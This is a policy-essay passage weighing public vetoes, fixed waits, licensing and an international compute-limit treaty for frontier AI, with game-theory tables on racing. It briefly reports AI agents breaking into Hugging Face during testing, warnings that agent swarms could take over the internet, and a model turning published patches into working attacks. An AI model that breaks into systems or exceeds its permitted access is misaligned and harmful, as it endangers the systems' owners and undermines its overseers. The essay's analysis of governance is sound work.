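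Uren (2026) had already concluded in June that progress in open models made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That goes too far, because Anthropic's partners used those months to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Three months is useful to a hospital that fixes its systems quickly, but much less useful to a translator who doesn't want the technology at all.

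### What would change the timing?

The relevant lag is the time until the first comparable model from a developer the rule doesn't bind. An American law that covered both open and closed developers would stop Ergo but not Kimi, so the limit would still be three months. If China adopted the same rule, the limit might be much longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

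The assembly could also start nine months before the planned release, which could avoid any delay, but it would spend most of that time discussing a model that didn't exist yet. Starting when the company first uses the model internally would be a reasonable compromise and might save a few months.

Withholding a closed model might also slow its imitators somewhat, if they train their models on its answers. But GLM-5.3 arrived within months of Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was never generally released.

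The calculation also treats two models as equivalent if they get similar scores. A hosted assistant on a billion phones would affect far more jobs than a downloadable model that needs a rack of expensive chips. A refusal could therefore limit a model's effect on ordinary life for longer than three months, even while skilled attackers were using a downloadable model with similar scores.

### Behind the company's doors

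A company that loses a vote on releasing a model can keep using it for its own research. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, which a rule on release wouldn't have covered. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Amodei's later warning that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet. That may be too pessimistic, but the damage he describes could happen before a model had any customers. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model's weights.

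The refused model can also help build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the public refused three models in a row, the company could use each to develop the next, and the fourth vote would be on a system much further from anything people had tried.

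A company could also get around the requirement by selling a model's output instead of releasing the model. For example, a company barred from releasing its translation model could run the model itself and sell finished translations, and translators would still lose their work. The law could count selling the output as release, but it would then also have to deal with every product that the company's engineers had written with the model's help.

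The obvious solution is to require acceptance before internal use or training. Amodei's proposed legislation would impose safety requirements at both stages. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government or licensed testers could block training as well as release.

A regulator can assess an unreleased model in confidence, but telling millions of voters what it can do would also tell competitors and foreign intelligence services. The company would have to run the model to find out what to tell voters, so the rule would need an exemption for testing. It then wouldn't prevent attacks that begin during a test, as the Hugging Face attack did.

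### Who would police the ban?

Reaching into laboratories and other countries takes a lot of power, and one of Dean Ball's objections to the *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns who would hold it. Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Max Tegmark in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. His fundamental complaint there was that superintelligence, and a ban on it, are too vague as ideas. From there he argued roughly as follows:

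1. A ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and a plausible definition could also ban systems that people want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics.
2. Nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least big parts of one.
3. So if the ban is to end once somebody shows that superintelligence is safe, an approved group must be allowed to keep building.
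4. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel", which could itself be dangerous.

Ball also doubts that countries would cooperate. According to thezvi, he thinks that either somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, or a global body with "essentially unchecked power" will prevent it, and he considers the second outcome worse. He told his critics that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. A permanent ban would not involve approving any builders, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

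The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement as a declaration of values, saying that people first establish that they care about something and can then work out specific plans. That is a good reason to sign the Statement, but it doesn't explain how to enforce it. Alexander also questioned whether enforcement had to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

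The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is. During the debate, Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Someone who believed that figure could reasonably fear the cartel more than a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and at that level an overly powerful inspectorate seems the smaller danger.

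Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. He suggested that a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration could list harms that society won't tolerate, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and each company would have to show that its system was safe enough. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Regulators don't need a special ban on medicines that damage babies' limbs, because they ask for evidence about every side effect. Tegmark wrongly described the drug as a disaster for over 100,000 American babies. The FDA had kept it off the American market, so the true history supports his case for a regulator better than his version does.

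Ball answered that aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts and for how its makers manage risk, but don't require proof that it won't crash. He also pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system. That seems right, and a licensing office is very different from a world government. But it could license only developers in its jurisdiction, so foreign rivals would still be a problem. It would also enforce only the Statement's safety condition, so an expert panel could approve a superintelligence that most people didn't want.

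Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the choice between Ball's two possibilities. He argued that people can't look for a third unless they can publicly oppose the first without having to endorse the second. If those really were the only two, he couldn't see why anyone would choose the one he expects to kill everybody. His reply shows why a third possibility is worth looking for, but he didn't offer a design for one.

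### A design for an international ban

Scher and colleagues did. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its main rules depend on how many arithmetic operations go into training a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
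| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the figure at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

To check compliance, the coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Governments would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computing power.

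The chip limit would hardly affect a hobbyist with one graphics card, but the research rules might affect what he could publish. Scher and colleagues think the scheme would work technically if governments adopted it now. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than the present course would.

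An executive council with two initial members, the American and Chinese governments, would control the agreement, which is fairly close to what Ball fears. The two would at least watch each other, and their job would be to stop dangerous training, not to build a superintelligence themselves. But the public would have a say only through its governments, and Chinese citizens can't vote theirs out. To meet the Statement's second condition, the agreement would need another rule, for example that the council can't raise the limit until national parliaments or referendums approve.

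### Is the race a stag hunt?

Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others aren't cheating. Landemore and Tang think such assurance could be enough, because the race is a stag hunt, in which each party would hold back if it were confident the others would too. The table shows both sides' payoffs from the earlier example, with the company's first.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
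|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whether both sides slow down or both race, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep racing even though both dislike it. Anthropic has described its position in similar terms, arguing in a passage that Downes quotes that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

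The claim fails if racing alone is worth more than slowing down together. If each 3 in the table were a 5, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where trust doesn't help and the parties need penalties. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, racing while the other side slows down is worth 5 − *qF*, so slowing down together is better only if *qF* is greater than 1. If the chance of being caught is one half, the penalty must be greater than 2.

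A slowdown can also fail because too many companies are involved. In the original table, the company should slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose that one company racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, and that each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down. With three rivals, the chance that all of them slow down is 73 per cent, so the company should slow down too. With four, the chance is 66 per cent, so it should race.

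Developers may also have different preferences. One that is three months behind the leader could value a chance to overtake more than the leader values staying ahead. If that developer will race whatever happens, the leader's best response is to race too, and no witness can reassure the leader.

Public statements don't show which game the companies are playing. Parekh reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours. A company that planned to race would probably have agreed too, since it would like its rivals to slow down. That month's voluntary White House accord offers little more assurance. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. But Basu (2026) summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's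 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Governments could learn more by making an offer that is hard to fake. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But slowing down alone is bad in either game. The more important question is whether a government would still race if inspectors could show that its rival had stopped. Refusing a deal with such inspections would strongly suggest that it would.

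Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to serve as a witness that all sides believe. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a permanent assembly with roughly that scope, which formally exists because its founders launched it in New York in 2024. They name three backers, Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, none of which could make an American or Chinese developer grant access.

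### Weaker rules

A country could adopt something weaker than a public veto without waiting for a treaty, such as notice and comment, the procedure American agencies use when they write rules. A developer would publish its plans and test results, and people would have perhaps 60 days to respond. Comments can bring out a danger the developer missed, but the developer can still go ahead after reading them. The procedure has more force if a regulator makes the decision, because a court can then overturn a decision that ignored serious objections. Comments still don't measure public acceptance, because the people who choose to write in may not represent the public.

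A fixed wait would delay everyone, whatever the public thought. In November Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. These waits don't delay release, but they address part of the gap left by internal use. Parekh notes that Anthropic's staff may still use the model for safety and security work during the 14 days. They can also keep developing with older models, so a 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days.

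A different rule would require a 90-day wait before release. That is longer than the 64 days Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match a closed model, but shorter than the 95 days Kimi K3 took. Legislators could act during the wait and hospitals could repair their systems, but the model would come out on day 91 even if neither did anything.

A government could refuse to buy any model that an assembly had not approved, much as Frazier's council would choose the constitutions for federal contractors. This might persuade companies that sell to ministries and public hospitals to seek approval, but not developers that give their weights away, since they have no sales to lose.

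The most promising of these options is for the public to set limits in advance, through a citizens' assembly or parliament, and for a regulator to test each new model against those limits.

| Rule | What it could block | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Nothing by itself | A release that the company or regulator still favours |
| Fixed wait | Release, or use in building a successor, for a set time | Everything after the wait ends |
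| Purchasing conditions | Sales to the government | Private sales, internal use and free downloads |
| Limits set in advance | Any release or internal use that breaks them, within the country | Foreign models, and harms that nobody wrote a limit for |

Setting limits in advance also eases the timing problem, because the slow step, agreeing on the limits, happens before the model exists. If testing took two months, the regulator could finish before a rival three months behind caught up. Refusing a model would still keep its capabilities from the public only until the rival's model appeared, but a model that passed would no longer sit unused for half a year while people downloaded a less safe one.

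Amodei's plan already includes much of what enforcing an acceptance requirement would take. On Parekh's summary, it has capability thresholds that block a model from training or deployment unless its safety and security have improved to match. It leaves open whether the public would help set those thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. California could then hold a referendum on its own limits and block its residents' access to hosted models that broke them, but it couldn't stop residents from getting weights published in China.

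The limits would need frequent revision. People who wrote them in 2024 might have focused on biological weapons and not considered 1,000 AI agents working together. An assembly could update the limits every year, but between meetings the regulator would have to judge anything new itself.
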